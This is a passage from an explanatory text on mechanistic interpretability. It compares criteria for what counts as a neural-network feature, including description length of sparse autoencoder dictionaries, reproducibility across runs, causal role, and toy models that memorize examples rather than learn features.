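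Researchers at Anthropic tested this idea in May 2023 on synthetic data compressed into 32 dimensions. They varied the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, then measured the information in the dictionary and the lists together. Dictionaries with the true number of latents gave the best trade-offs between information and error. The method didn't work on the one-layer language model, because Bricken and colleagues found that total information generally didn't correspond to how sparse or interpretable the latents were. A dictionary with hundreds of latents active at once could need less information than a sparser, less accurate one.

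Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a simple upper bound for the message about one input:

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the dictionary size, so naming a latent takes log₂ D bits, and B is the number of bits for its strength. With B = 7, the lengths for GPT-2 are:

| Description | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| The 768 raw activations | 5,376 |
| An SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active | 1,405 |
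| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 for the last row, apparently from multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it loses 7% of the variance.

These figures leave out the dictionary, because its length normally stays fixed as the data grow. But if the dictionary can grow without limit, leaving it out makes very fine latents look more efficient than they are. With one latent for each of a billion recorded activations, a message takes only about 37 bits, but the dictionary has to list all billion activations at 5,376 bits each.

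The criterion gave sensible results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each on in 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. A dictionary can have latents for A and B, or for "A only", "B only" and "both". The lengths below follow from the paper's formulas, with frequencies chosen for illustration:

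| Inputs with both features | Two latents, bits per input | Three latents, bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 |

By this measure, giving "both" its own latent becomes worthwhile when "both" occurs in about 2.5% of inputs. A sparsity penalty would favour doing so in every row.

However, the difference comes entirely from encoding each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so a code that took account of which latents fire together would give them equal lengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately because people need to understand each one without checking all the others, so their criterion depends partly on the needs of human readers.

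The choice of code also determines whether a parent feature is kept. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. Latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits. Latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits if we encode them separately, but 0.569 if we encode "bird" only when "animal" is on. Separate encoding therefore favours removing the general "animal" latent, while conditional encoding favours keeping it by only 0.004 bits.

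It is even harder to say what counts as a single feature when features are continuous. For the circle in the section on continuous features, cutting the permitted error to a quarter doubles the number of latents and adds one bit to the message. The number of latents in the shortest description therefore depends on how much error we allow.

### Reproducibility

A latent that reappears with a new random seed, new data and a new dictionary size is unlikely to be an accident of training. Peng and colleagues use an analogy to language to explain why reappearance might identify real units. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by coining the word "sidewalktree", but they would then need another word to remove the sidewalk when describing a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are therefore better. The researchers also mention Swadesh lists, which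 contain concepts that nearly all languages have words for, such as "river" and "knee".

This criterion works well for the circle, because the latents' positions are arbitrary and should change between runs. It works less well for features that depend on each other. If every tree stood beside a sidewalk, every language might have the word "sidewalktree", but its reappearance wouldn't show that the concept was basic. A rare feature can also fail the test even if the network uses it, because most dictionaries have too few latents to include it.

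### What later layers distinguish

The criteria so far barely cover what the network does with its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the concept's presence or expression. The structure could be a direction, a curve or something else, and the network may have several such structures for the same concept.

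Evidence for a causal role has to come from interventions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from being present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale. The "starts with S" direction inside the "short" latent passed a stronger test, ablation. In the network that predicted compass directions between cities, the same approach supports an account based on two coordinates over one based on a thousand city features.

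But different later steps may divide the same activations differently. Suppose one layer adds the readings for "poodle" and "terrier" to predict "leash", while another uses only "poodle" to predict "curly". The two readings act as one feature for the first prediction and as two for the second. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues, more radically, that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. If so, even a perfect SAE could find features other than the ones the model computes with.

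### A resolution suited to a purpose

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true decomposition. They argue that feature splitting looks like a fault only if we assume there is one. Biologists can describe a neuron firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is more real. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network's behaviour.

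The one "San Francisco" latent and the eleven that replaced it would then be compatible descriptions at different resolutions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes a more formal version of this idea that borrows from renormalisation, which physicists use to move between fine and coarse descriptions. An "effective feature" is a coarse, possibly composite unit that accounts for most of the contribution to some measurement at a given scale.

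Absorption is a problem for the view that every dictionary describes the same features at a coarser or finer level of detail. A "dog" latent that doesn't activate on poodles is neither a coarse description of dogs nor a fine one. So even if several decompositions are legitimate, some are worse than others for a given purpose.

### When a network stores its examples

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) provides a hard case for all these criteria. The researchers trained the 2022 toy model on a limited number of examples, with 10,000 equally important features and, in the clearest runs, two hidden dimensions. Each feature was absent 99.9% of the time, so an example contained about ten features, and only about one pair of examples in a hundred shared one. They also scaled all examples to the same length.

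With few training examples, the feature directions looked scattered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With thousands of examples, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995. In between, neither pattern was clear, and the average error on new data rose to a peak before falling again.

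Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the result and found that the networks switched to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times. This held at different levels of sparsity and weight decay. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four ordinary features, so a single network can store both individual examples and features.

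A network trained on five examples therefore has a pentagon of examples, and one trained on thousands has a pentagon of features. The shape alone doesn't reveal which is which. The criteria give these answers:

| Criterion | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Examples and features | Examples and features |
| Understandable property | Examples and features | Examples and features |
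| Neuron in a large enough network | Unclear | All 10,000 features |
| Finest latents | Examples | The five features and combinations of them |
| Shortest description | Examples | The five features |
| Reproducibility | Depends on what changes | Possibly none |
| Later computation | Examples | The five features |
| Purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |

The first two criteria can't show that anything changed, because "Is this the third training example?" is a function of the input that anyone can understand. The large-network definition is unclear because it doesn't specify the training data. A huge network trained on five examples might dedicate a neuron to each, while one trained on unlimited data would probably learn the 10,000 features.

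Description length handles the switch well. With five examples, naming one takes about 2.3 bits, while listing its ten or so features and their strengths takes about 200. With 10,000 examples, naming one takes about 13 bits. Reporting the pentagon's five features takes less than 0.1 bits on average, because they are nearly always all absent. (These figures are not from the paper, and they ignore the small contributions of the other features.)

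Reproducibility is the most misleading test. If we keep the five examples and change the seed, the same units should reappear, but if we change the examples, they all disappear. Even in the large-data network, another run could easily learn a different five, because all 10,000 features are equally common and important. The units would fail the test even though each network does store them.

We could apply the criterion based on later computation by removing one of the ten features from a stored example and running the network again. If the network stores whole examples, the missing feature should reappear in its output, but we would have no reason to expect this if it stores features separately.

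A description can fail to fit a network whatever our purpose in using it. For example, someone interested only in features will still find a messy scatter in the network trained on little data, and will need to know about the examples it stored to predict its errors.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of the confusion comes from using "feature" for different kinds of thing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the word's meanings, and attributes this variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, and its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If a dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco, the model may not have eleven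 contents, or even eleven vehicles, because latents are part of the dictionary, not the model.

Several disputes from earlier sections have a part that an experiment could settle and a part that depends on how we use the word:

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in physics | Does it affect predictions beyond the separate effects of "the" and physics? | Is any combination with an effect of its own a new feature? |
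| Cat faces and car fronts | Does the neuron respond to other objects with the same shape? | Can a shape without a name be one feature? |
| A "dog" latent that misses poodles | Does the network use a general dog direction when it reads about poodles? | Is the latent still a "dog" latent? |
| Days of the week | Do positions between two days have consistent effects? | Is a circle one feature or two coordinates? |

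Whether atomic features exist is also partly a question of fact. Peng and colleagues predict that broad latents will return in large enough dictionaries with suitable sparsity, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Whether a feature can have more than one dimension is closer to a choice of wording. Two researchers could agree about every activation on the weekday circle and the result of every intervention, and still disagree about whether the circle is one feature, two or seven.
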